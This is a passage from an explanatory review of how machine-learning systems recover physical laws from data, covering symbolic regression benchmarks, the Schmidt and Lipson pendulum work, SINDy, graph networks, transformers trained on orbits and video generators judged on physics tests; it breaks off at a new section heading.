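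Shojaee and colleagues designed LLM-SRBench in 2025 to make this harder. It has 239 problems, according to *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026). *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how they made the two kinds of problem. For one kind, they took a known equation and solved it for one of its inputs. The pendulum formula, for example, would become L = gT²/(4π²). For the other, they combined familiar terms with invented but plausible ones, producing 128 new equations in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science.

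Rearranging the equations only partly prevents a model from relying on memory, since a model that recognises the pendulum can recall the usual formula and do the algebra. The invented terms are a better test of learning from data, because the complete equation can't have appeared in the model's training text. Even then, its training can help it guess the kinds of terms that scientists tend to write, which the benchmark deliberately allows.

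LLM-SRBench scores the form of an equation separately from the accuracy of its predictions. A second language model replaces the numbers in the proposed formula with adjustable constants and judges whether any values of those constants would make the formula equivalent to the true equation. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* reports that this second model sometimes mistakenly altered the constants in the true equation, and the researchers added a safeguard against this.

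By this measure, the methods that *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* compared recovered only a single-digit percentage of the equations. Predicting the numbers accurately seems easier, at least in some subjects. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports how often formulas from an earlier method, LLM-SR, gave predictions accurate to within 1 percent. With a small, eight-billion-parameter language model, LLM-SR reached 60 percent on the materials problems, 34 percent on the rearranged equations and 7 percent on the physics problems. *L2G-SR* reports better results than the earlier methods in every category, using the same model and an even smaller one. Models this small are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so these scores do not show how well the best current systems would do.

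*Think like a Scientist* argues that most of these methods go from the data to an equation too directly. Its own system is closer to AI Feynman's approach, with a language model that runs physics-based tools on the data, looks for intermediate structure and uses what it finds to guide its choice of equation.

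## Laws recovered from recorded motion and video

A recording of a moving object doesn't specify which quantity a law should predict. To recover a law, a program has to estimate how fast each quantity changes, and it may also have to work out which quantities matter. Some programs have needed a few hundred samples and others half a million time steps. They also differ in how much information the researchers gave them beforehand.

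### Energy from a few hundred samples

*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes the program that supporters of the three-frame claim have cited. Schmidt and Lipson used cameras to track infrared markers on four devices from undergraduate physics laboratories: a mass between springs on a nearly frictionless air track, two masses joined by springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Their supplement lists 870 samples for the single mass, 495 for the two masses, 556 for the pendulum, and 1,520 for the double pendulum.

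The program used a genetic search to look for a conserved quantity, such as a pendulum's energy. But infinitely many useless formulas also stay constant or nearly constant while the system moves. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for any angle θ, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ²) hardly changes because θ² is small compared with 100.

Schmidt and Lipson therefore required each formula to predict how the variables change together. If f(θ, ω) is constant, then a small change in the angle must come with a change in the angular velocity ω that cancels its effect on f, so

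Δω/Δθ = −(∂f/∂θ)/(∂f/∂ω)

where ∂f/∂θ is the rate at which f changes when only θ changes. For a one-metre pendulum, a correct formula is ω² − 19.6 cos θ. At an angle of 30 degrees and an angular velocity of 2 radians per second, it predicts a ratio of −2.45, which the program can compare with the ratio in the recording. The formula sin²θ + cos²θ gives zero divided by zero and so predicts nothing. The other useless formula fails because it does not contain ω.

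The choice of variables influenced what kind of law the program found. It found the equation of a circle when given only the positions of the pendulum's bob, the energy when given angles and angular velocities, and the equation of motion when also given accelerations.

The range of motion also affected which laws the program found. It needed swings of about 40 degrees to each side to find the pendulum's exact law instead of a small-angle approximation. Given only fast, chaotic motion of the double pendulum, it found conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when the arms move so fast that gravity has little effect. Given only slow swings, it found small-angle approximations. It found the exact energy formula only when given both kinds of motion.

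Schmidt and Lipson supplied their program with addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. When they removed sine and cosine, the program returned the pendulum's law as ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴, which is close to the first few terms of the cosine's power series. It produced about ten formulas of different lengths for each system, and a person chose one. The search took from a few minutes to more than 30 hours on 32 processor cores. Starting the double-pendulum search with terms from the simpler systems reduced its time from 30 to 40 hours down to seven or eight.

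Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and lengths, and the program found how the numbers in the energy formula depend on those masses and lengths. Of the numbers with units, only 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity, was the same for every pendulum. The program recovered the form of the formula and its constants, but a person still had to recognise that the formula described energy and that 19.6 came from gravity.

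### How much of the work the program did

In a 2009 online discussion, a supporter of Yudkowsky's claim presented the program as a proof of concept. A critic replied that the researchers had already done most of the thinking by reducing the camera images to a few angles, choosing devices heavy enough that air resistance hardly mattered, and telling the program to look for conserved quantities. The critic compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits it needed to pick the right hypothesis, then acting surprised when it found the last one. The supporter answered that a person would need years to find the formula by hand from the same numbers. Yudkowsky agreed with the critic that the program did not support his claim, and called it mostly a rigged demonstration.

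The figure of 89 bits out of 90 was only an illustration, and it understates how hard the search was. Schmidt and Lipson estimate that the program was searching a space of about 10¹⁰⁸ formulas. Singling out one of them takes about 359 bits, although many are equivalent. But the three-frame claim is about how little data a learner needs, and the experiment is better evidence of how fast a program can search. The pendulum's law has a single constant, and the program had 556 samples to find it. Schmidt and Lipson measured how noise and complexity affected the search, but not how short a recording would have been enough.

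The supporter also predicted that the program would cope with air resistance, while the critic predicted that it would fail if it had the same sensors and variables. The critic was right in principle about conserved quantities. With drag, every swing ends with the pendulum hanging at rest, so a continuous function of angle and velocity that stays constant during each swing must have the same value for all swings. Such a function is useless. But a program that also receives accelerations can look for an equation of motion instead. In one of Schmidt and Lipson's simulated tests, the law for a mass on a spring included a term proportional to velocity.

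Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, raised a more technical objection. For systems with more than two variables, the published method of scoring a formula f uses the left side of

(f_y + f_x · dx/dy) / (f_x + f_y · dy/dx) = dx/dy

where f_x and f_y are the rates at which f changes with x and y. It then compares the result with the value of dx/dy in the recording. But the two sides are equal for every f, since multiplying the denominator by dx/dy gives the numerator. Every formula would therefore get a perfect score.

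Hillar and Sommer suspect that the program actually used a different score, which can check whether the effects of a single position and its own velocity cancel. For a quantity to be conserved, the effects of all the positions and velocities only have to cancel in total. For energy, they also cancel within each pair because of Hamilton's equations, a general form of the laws of classical mechanics. If Hillar and Sommer are right, the scoring contained some physics, although Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. The objection matters little for the single pendulum, which has only one such pair. Schmidt responded with a rebuttal to an earlier version of the critique, Hillar and Sommer's *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009).

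*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reviews the many other methods researchers have since developed for finding conserved quantities. Some need relatively little data. In an experiment in *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024), 100 data points were enough to find a system's second conserved quantity, but 50 were not.

### Choosing a few terms from a list

A genetic search is slow because it builds formulas from scratch. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a much faster method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). It assumes that the governing equation is a sum of a few terms from a list that the user writes in advance. The program estimates the rate of change of each variable, fits all the terms at once, deletes those with small coefficients and refits the rest. It repeats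 the last two steps until there are no more terms to delete.

A damped oscillator shows how this works. Suppose its two variables obey

x′ = −0.1x + 2y and y′ = −2x − 0.1y

and that someone has four measurements, with small errors in the rate of change of x:

| Time | x | y | Measured x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.79 | 0 | −1.85 | −3.72 |
| 1.57 | −1.71 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2.36 | 0 | 1.58 | 3.14 |

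If the library contains x, y and x², the best fit to these four rows is

x′ = −0.099x + 2.001y + 0.007x²

With a threshold of 0.05, the program deletes the x² term, refits the other two, and gets x′ = −0.096x + 2.001y, which has the right form and nearly the right constants. But if the true damping coefficient were 0.03 instead of 0.1, the program would probably delete the damping term too with the same threshold, and report an oscillator with no damping.

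Brunton and colleagues tested the method on this oscillator with a library of all 21 polynomial terms in x and y up to degree five. The method kept the correct two terms in each equation, giving x′ = −0.1015x + 2.0027y for the first.

They also simulated the chaotic Lorenz system for 100 time units, producing 100,000 samples. The program chose the correct seven terms across the three equations, each of which had 56 candidates, and its constants were within 0.03 percent of the true values. When the researchers added errors with a typical size of 1 to the rates of change, the program still recovered a constant of 28 as 27.998.

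This makes the method look more tolerant of noise than it would be with real measurements, because the researchers left the values of the variables exact. Anyone who records only those values has to calculate the rates of change from them. With 0.001 time units between samples, an error of 0.0014 in each value, roughly 0.02 percent of the variable's spread, causes an error of about 1 in a rate calculated from the samples on either side. Brunton and colleagues recommend smoothing the data first. In a test with noisy measurements of a different system, the method chose the right terms but got some constants wrong by almost 8 percent.

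The form of the equation can also be wrong when the data cover too few conditions. Brunton and colleagues simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds a regular pattern of whirlpools. They reduced the 292,500 numbers that described the flow to three variables, x, y and z. The pattern seemed to need cubic terms, but fluid equations contain only quadratic ones, and researchers had debated for 15 years how the pattern could arise from them. SINDy found a quadratic law when the data included the flow's approach to the regular pattern, but a cubic law when the data included only the settled pattern. Once the pattern settles, z equals x² + y² in suitable units, so the quadratic term xz and the cubic term x(x² + y²) have the same value and fit the data equally well.

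The fitting step needs at least as many samples as the library has terms, 21 for the oscillator and 56 for the Lorenz system. Brunton and colleagues assume many more samples than this. In principle, related methods can find a short equation from fewer samples than terms if the samples are varied enough. Researchers have adapted SINDy to harder data. *Physics-informed learning of governing equations from scarce data* (2020) cites a version for controlling machines in what its developers call the low-data limit, and *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos* (2023) cites a toolkit for very noisy measurements.

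### Thirty years of the solar system

When many bodies pull on one another, a list of possible terms becomes very long. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues first used a neural network to learn the forces, then looked for a formula. Their data covered 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, at half-hour intervals. They trained the network on 30 years of motion (about 526,000 time steps) and kept another three years for testing.

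The model is a graph network that treats the bodies as points and connects every pair with a line, 465 in all. For each line, the network calculates a force from the positions of the two bodies. It adds up the forces on each body and divides the total by an adjustable number for that body to predict its acceleration. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network, so each comes to act as a mass.

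The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2 percent, but its predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The researchers then took 500 examples of the forces it had learned and gave them to PySR. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −G·M₁M₂·r/r³

where the r on top is the displacement between the bodies, including its direction, and the r below is the distance. This is Newton's law of gravitation. It predicted the orbits better than the network that had produced the examples.

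The estimated masses were wrong by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury, Venus and the small moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. The data limit these estimates, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity and can be inferred only from its effect on other bodies.

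Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended on what they supplied. They built Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, into the network's structure. The network could use only the displacement between bodies, not their location in space. Random rotations of the data during training taught it that direction makes no difference either. They also gave PySR the distance already calculated. The system only had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses, a much smaller task than Newton's.

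The network also learned from data that were cleaner than raw observations. They came from NASA's Horizons system, which provides orbits that astronomers have calculated by fitting a theory of gravity to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements.

Someone who assumes a power law can recover the law from the orbits of the Earth and Mars alone. A neural network starts with far more possible forces and needs many more examples to rule them out, so the 526,000 time steps do not measure how much data the law requires.

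### Forces in a dusty plasma

In a study at Emory University, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to a system whose forces physicists did not fully know. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, published in PNAS in 2025, examines tiny plastic spheres floating in a plasma, a gas containing free electrons and charged atoms called ions. The spheres are negatively charged and repel each other, but ions stream down past each one and form a positively charged wake beneath it. A higher sphere's wake can attract a lower sphere, so the forces between them need not be equal and opposite.

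Yu and colleagues ran five experiments with between 9 and 18 particles and tracked each particle in three dimensions with a scanning sheet of laser light. An experiment with 15 particles lasted 49.4 seconds, with a measurement every 0.005 seconds, or about 9,900 in all. They used a magnet to keep the particles circulating. Groups of fewer than about nine particles tended to form a rotating crystal in which the distances between particles stayed nearly the same, so recording them would have provided little information about how the force changes with distance.

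Three small neural networks learned the forces between particles, the force from the surroundings and the drag from the gas. The researchers assumed that horizontal accelerations obey Newton's second law, that particles interact in pairs, that the force between two particles does not depend on where in the horizontal plane the pair is, and that drag is proportional to velocity. They did not require the forces between two particles to be equal and opposite. The solar-system network could not have represented the forces in this plasma, because its structure includes that requirement, which is Newton's third law.

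To limit the effect of noise, Yu and colleagues multiplied each side of the equation of motion by a smooth curve that fades to zero at both ends of a 0.08-second window, then integrated over the window. Integration by parts replaces the derivatives of the noisy positions with derivatives of the smooth curve, which are known exactly, so the researchers did not have to calculate accelerations directly.

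The networks accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in acceleration in data not used for training. Individual forces among the three could still be wrong, because an error in one can offset an error in another. To check this, the researchers estimated every particle's mass from the drag and again from the forces between particles, and the two estimates agreed well.

The learned forces conflicted with two common assumptions. Physicists expected the screening length, which sets how quickly the repulsion fades with distance, to depend only on the plasma, but it varied by almost a factor of three between pairs and was longer for larger particles. A standard theory implies that a particle's charge grows as the cube root of its mass, an exponent of about 0.33. The measured exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. At an exponent of 0.80, doubling the mass raises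 the charge by 74 percent, compared with 26 percent in the theory.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the method had created these differences by simulating particles that followed the cube-root rule. The networks recovered the simulated charges correctly, which suggests that the real particles do depart from the rule. The measured screening length is less certain because it partly reflects the wakes. Adding wakes to the simulation made the length appear 35 percent shorter.

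The networks produced curves of force against distance. To get charges and screening lengths, the researchers fitted those curves with an existing formula, which did not match them exactly. They found that the formula's constants behave differently from what the theory assumes, and they could not fully explain why. Emory University (2025) describes the work as one of relatively few cases in which AI has discovered new physical laws, which is too strong if a law means a compact rule. PNAS later gave the paper one of its annual Cozzarelli Prizes, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). Yu and Burton report that the method fails when the force between two particles depends on the other particles around them.

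### From pixels to coordinates

In all these studies, people or tracking software had turned images into positions before the learning began. In *Symbolic Pregression*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) tried to automate that step. They generated videos of a rocket moving in front of a fixed background with no force, under gravity, in a magnetic field or under a spring-like force. Each type of motion had 100 to 150 clips of about 30 frames, or 3,000 to 5,000 frames in total. Each frame had 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and the program had to discover that two numbers were enough to give the rocket's position.

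The program consists of three neural networks. An encoder turns each frame into a few numbers, a decoder rebuilds the frame from those numbers, and a third network predicts the next set of numbers from the previous two. The third network needs two sets because one frame does not show the rocket's velocity.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee useful coordinates. If no force acts on the rocket, its height y in successive frames follows the simple rule

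y₃ = 2y₂ − y₁

A network that uses z = y³ instead can predict the frames just as well, but its rule is z₃ = (2∛z₂ − ∛z₁)³. There are infinitely many such alternatives, and most have much more complicated rules. Udrescu and Tegmark found that their networks learned needlessly complicated coordinates by default, so they added a penalty for rules that are not linear. This let the program find simple laws even when a simulated lens had badly warped the video. The penalty also favours the kinds of motion they tested first, all of which follow linear rules.

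With only two numbers per frame, the encoder's map of the rocket's positions also contained folds that training could not undo. The researchers gave it five numbers, enough to unfold the map, and then found that two directions accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. Stretching or tilting the resulting coordinates leaves the rules linear, so the program chose the frame of reference that jointly made the equations for several experiments as simple as possible. A separate symbolic regression step then found the equations.

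The networks used the thousands of frames largely to learn to pick out objects in images, because they started with no representation of an object. Their task was also simpler than analyzing a real film, since it involved a single object that did not rotate and a still background.

### Counting the hidden variables

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, which Lipson co-wrote, takes up one of the complaints from the 2009 dispute and acknowledges that his earlier program was given the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The new method starts from video of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp, a flame and an inflatable dancing figure, and estimates how many variables are needed to describe each one.

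A neural network first learns to predict the next two frames from the previous two, passing the information through a list of numbers much shorter than the frames but longer than necessary. Each pair of frames becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number in the list. The program then counts how many other points lie within a small distance of each point. Doubling that distance doubles the count if the points lie along a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and in general multiplies it by 2 to the power of the number of variables. A single pendulum should have two variables, the angle and the angular velocity. A second network then compresses the list to that many numbers.

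The estimated number of variables depends on the method. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) compares a newer method with the earlier one on the same videos. For an elastic double pendulum, which has six variables, the two estimates were 4.46 and 6.00. For the flame, they were about 8 and 10, and the true number is unknown.

Finding the correct number of variables does not establish what they represent. For a pendulum, they may be complicated combinations of angle and angular velocity that jump while the pendulum swings smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) adds a requirement that the variables change smoothly. For a mass on a spring, a pendulum, a double pendulum and the flow past a cylinder, it also trains a network to give the direction and speed of change at each state. Researchers can use this network in place of a governing equation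 to make predictions, but they cannot read the law from it as they can from θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ.

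## Networks that predict motion without stating a law

The network trained on the solar system's orbits needed a separate program to search for the formula of Newton's law. Most networks that predict motion have no such second step. They take in past positions or video frames and produce the next ones, and whatever rule they follow is spread across millions of adjustable numbers. Accurate predictions do not show that this rule is the physical law. Kepler's ellipses predict a planet's position almost as well as Newton's gravitation does, but they do not predict tides or the path of a cannonball.

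Researchers look for the difference in several ways. They can test the network under new conditions, such as a ball that moves faster than any in its training videos. They can fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. A network that already represents the force on a planet should need only a few examples to learn to report that force. They can also use a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers reproduces a quantity such as force.

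### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the other half. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the sequences came to 20 billion tokens, the units it reads and predicts.

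On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. A high figure is easy to reach here, because planets move little between most observations and repeating the last position already accounts for about 99.8 percent. Compared with that method, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

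The researchers then tested whether the transformer could easily learn to predict forces. They began with our solar system, where they calculated the true force on each planet at every point and scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. After they fine-tuned the transformer on 1 percent of these forces, it predicted the rest poorly.

For a larger test, they used only the strength of the force. They fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. Only the distance changes during an orbit, so these two moments are enough to work out the effect of the masses. They then gave PySR 1,000 of the transformer's predictions for moments that closely resembled its training examples, together with the true masses and distances. They repeated this last step for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

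PySR returned a different formula for each sample. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

and another was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

where m₁ is one of the two masses and r is the distance between the bodies. Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all.

As a control, the researchers used a very simple method that predicts the force from the two training examples with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's m₁m₂/r² from these predictions in all five samples, so the failure was not due to PySR or to a lack of examples.

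Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for this, because all the samples came from the same set of predictions. If those predictions follow no simple formula, PySR will fit whatever accidental pattern each sample contains. The test does show that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law.

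The control also had the advantage of receiving the planet's mass, which the transformer could not infer from the orbit. But this does not explain the poor results for our solar system, where the scaling had removed the masses from the problem, or the result of a follow-up test, in which the researchers trained a transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The motion of such a pair does reveal the masses, but PySR returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

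In another test, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each containing 100 values of an arbitrary combination of the quantities that determine a planet's motion, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer had organised orbits by those quantities, the copies would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

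Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a network might instead learn only what its predictions require. A transformer trained on game transcripts predicted a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. When researchers fine-tuned a similar network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. To predict the next move, the network had needed only enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal.

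### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much of the orbit transformer's failure came from how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. An untrained transformer has no information about which bins are next to each other, so it has to learn this from the data.

The trained transformer had learned only a rough map of positions. When Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to it, the probe accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this badly will have trouble calculating distances, which it needs to calculate the force. The researchers acknowledge that the transformer might store a better map in a form that a linear probe misses.

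The bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide, also hide much of the effect of gravity. In three weekly observations of the Earth, the Sun's pull puts the third position only about one bin away from where a straight line through the first two would put it. The latest few positions therefore give little information about the force, and a network can make better predictions by using a long stretch of the orbit.

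The map improved with fewer bins or more data, but in tests on simple waves, doubling the number of bins required slightly more than twice as much data to get an equally good map. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates. With continuous coordinates, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the Sun or flew away. The network learned to correct such errors when random noise was added to the positions during training.

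With both changes in place, the network still did not arrive at Newton's solution. That took a third change, a limit on how much of the past the network could use. For short time steps, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two, r₀ and r₁, measured from the Sun:

next position ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − GM·dt²·r₁/|r₁|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the Sun's pull. M is the Sun's mass and dt is the time step. Liu and colleagues compared networks that could use only two past positions with networks that could use 100. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse:

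| Past positions available | Share of variation in force that the probe recovers | Share of variation in the ellipse that the probe recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Given a long history of positions, the network appears to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, whereas with only two positions it appears to calculate a force. The network with the longer history predicted the orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's method of calculating a force.

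These assumptions are weaker than those of the solar-system network that yielded Newton's formula, since that network had two of his laws of motion built in. But limiting the network to two positions still builds in part of the answer, that force determines acceleration. The simulated orbits also all had the same GM. Two positions would not have been enough for Vafa and colleagues' data, where the star's mass varied tenfold and had to be inferred from the motion.

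Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so their results do not show whether the two-position network would pass it. The results are better evidence about why the first transformer failed. The data also impose a limit, because orbits conserve energy and so fit more than one law. Shumaylov and colleagues point out that this puts an upper bound on how well a network trained on such systems can generalise.

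### Balls that copy the nearest example

A video generator has to recover motion from pixels. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators from scratch on simulated videos of one or two coloured balls. The balls moved at a constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell while moving sideways. Each generator received the first three frames, enough to work out a ball's velocity, and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers then measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

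In the simplest case, the law is that the ball keeps its velocity. A video generator with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average error of 0.012 for balls within the training range of speeds, 1 to 4. The same measurement on the true videos gave 0.010, so the generator was nearly perfect within that range. For balls outside it, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

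More training data did not reliably reduce errors outside the training range. A medium-sized generator's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. A generator with 456 million parameters did no better.

Kang and colleagues found that the generators tended to imitate the closest training example. They trained one on slow and fast balls, leaving out speeds between 1.25 and 3.75. When the opening frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the generator tended to speed it up or slow it down to match the training videos. When they left out a narrower range, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Another generator, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction for no reason.

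Colour had more influence than shape on which example the generator copied. The researchers trained one generator on red balls and blue squares, then tested it on blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the object changed into the shape that had its colour in training.

The generators did better at combining familiar things in new ways. In a more complicated simulator, each scene contained four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing. When the training videos covered only six of the other 60, people judged 67 percent of the generated test videos physically implausible. When they covered all 60, this fell to 10 percent. The number of training videos also rose from 600,000 to six million, so greater variety may not account for the whole improvement.

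Some errors came from ambiguous images. When a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, the pixels did not show whether it would fit through, and the generator sometimes produced a believable video with the wrong outcome.

### Noticing impossible events

Psychologists study what infants understand about objects by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta. V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos with parts hidden. It predicts an abstract summary of the hidden parts rather than their pixels, and another part of the network learns to compute that summary.

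The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that differed in one respect, which made one of them physically impossible. In one pair, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in the first video but never reappears in the second. They counted V-JEPA as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. It was correct for 98 percent of the pairs on the IntPhys test, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50 percent. These are best-case scores, because the researchers chose the number of past frames that worked best for each physical property.

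A network that predicted pixels scored close to chance, as did two language models from 2024 that could take video as input. V-JEPA did better than chance after training on 128 hours of video, which is little for such networks but amounts to almost 14 million frames at 30 frames a second.

V-JEPA's scores varied widely between physical properties. In GRASP, one version scored 98 percent on whether objects had support, compared with 58 percent for untrained networks. On gravity, it scored 75 percent, compared with 55. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that objects cannot pass through each other. Nor did it do significantly better on gravity in InfLevel.

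Noticing that a ball has vanished requires something like the concept of a lasting object, but not an equation for how the ball moves. Kang and colleagues' generators had nearly the opposite abilities. They reproduced familiar speeds almost exactly but could turn a ball into a square.

### Scores for newer video generators

The largest generators of 2026 have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the ones Kang and colleagues trained, and they learn from real video. Physics-IQ, a widely used test of such models, contains 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. The experimenters carried out each one twice and filmed it from three angles. A generator receives a text description and either a single image or the first three seconds of video, and has to produce the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where,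 when and how much things move, and in its pixels. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear or incorrect descriptions for 69 of the test's 198 videos. In 59 videos, movement unrelated to the experiment affected the score. They corrected these faults and changed the scoring, so the old and new scores are not comparable. On the new version, six generators given a single image scored between 25 and 35.

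The best scores have since risen. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gives a generator an internal forecast of the scene from a V-JEPA-type network and trains it to refine that forecast. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, take a different approach and measure whether generated videos obey particular laws. The highest scores in these papers and in *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of models from NVIDIA, are:

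| Test | Source and month | Best score from one image | Best score from a video clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ, original scoring | *Cosmos 3*, June 2026 | 48.9 | 63.4 |
| Physics-IQ Verified | *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, October 2026 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| World Models' Last Exam in Physics | Gao and colleagues, October 2026 | 57.8 | not tested |

The Physics-IQ scores in the table come from generating several videos and selecting one. Without this selection, Cosmos 3 scored 43.8 and 59.7 on the original scale.

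Current generators therefore score well below a second take, but part of the gap has little to do with physics. Rewriting the text descriptions raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the new wording stopped the camera from moving. In October 2025, Sora 2 had scored 40.6 with the old wording, so the service's performance had also changed.

A generator can also improve by training on similar examples. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, a two-billion-parameter model scored about 31 from a single image. After ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmark's videos from the central camera, it scored about 41 on the same experiments filmed from the left and right. With the added forecast, it reached 51. The table omits these results because the model had already been trained on videos of the same experiments.

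Gao and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring whether motion follows physical laws. Many of its 40 tasks use ratios that do not depend on the picture's scale or the film's speed. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before returning to its starting height. Two pendulums of equal length should take the same time to swing even if their bobs have different masses. The researchers generated 1,280 videos with eight models, and the best model averaged 57.8 out of 100. A video earns no credit for physics if objects vanish or change too much to measure reliably, so a low score does not always mean that the motion broke a law.

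*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also cautions that a generated apple might fall because the text described the fall, and not because the model represents the dynamics of the scene. Rädsch and colleagues try to avoid this by describing the setup but not the outcome. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. The scores are consistent with this, but they are not a repeat of Kang and colleagues' test, because with real video it is hard to tell whether a scene lies outside the model's training data.

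### What a failed test shows

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, even though all three models could have written down Newton's law of gravitation if asked. A similar test could mislead a developer who wants to check that a model lacks some piece of physics.

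The orbit transformer probably does not represent force. It failed when researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, and a separate linear probe of its internal numbers found only a rough map of the positions it would need to calculate forces. It might still represent force in a form that neither brief fine-tuning nor a linear probe can detect, but its predictions do not require this.

Kang and colleagues' result is harder to explain away, because the task was the same as in training and only the balls' speeds and sizes had changed. Whatever rule the generators followed did not hold outside the training range, so it was not a law. They might contain a correct rule that they fail to apply at unfamiliar speeds, but that rule would not help predict those cases.

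A successful probe can also mislead. A probe recovered about 90 percent of the variation in force from the network given 100 past positions, even though that network seems to have predicted orbits by fitting ellipses. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions can be read from a network's internal numbers, an ordinary probe cannot show which one the network uses.

A more direct test is to change the internal numbers and see how the predictions change. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports an experiment in which researchers replaced a generator's internal forecast with one from a different video, while keeping the first image, the text and the random starting noise the same. The generated motion shifted towards that video's motion. This is good evidence that the generator uses the forecast, although the forecast could come from either a law or a collection of remembered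 examples.

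## Language models that run experiments in worlds with altered physics

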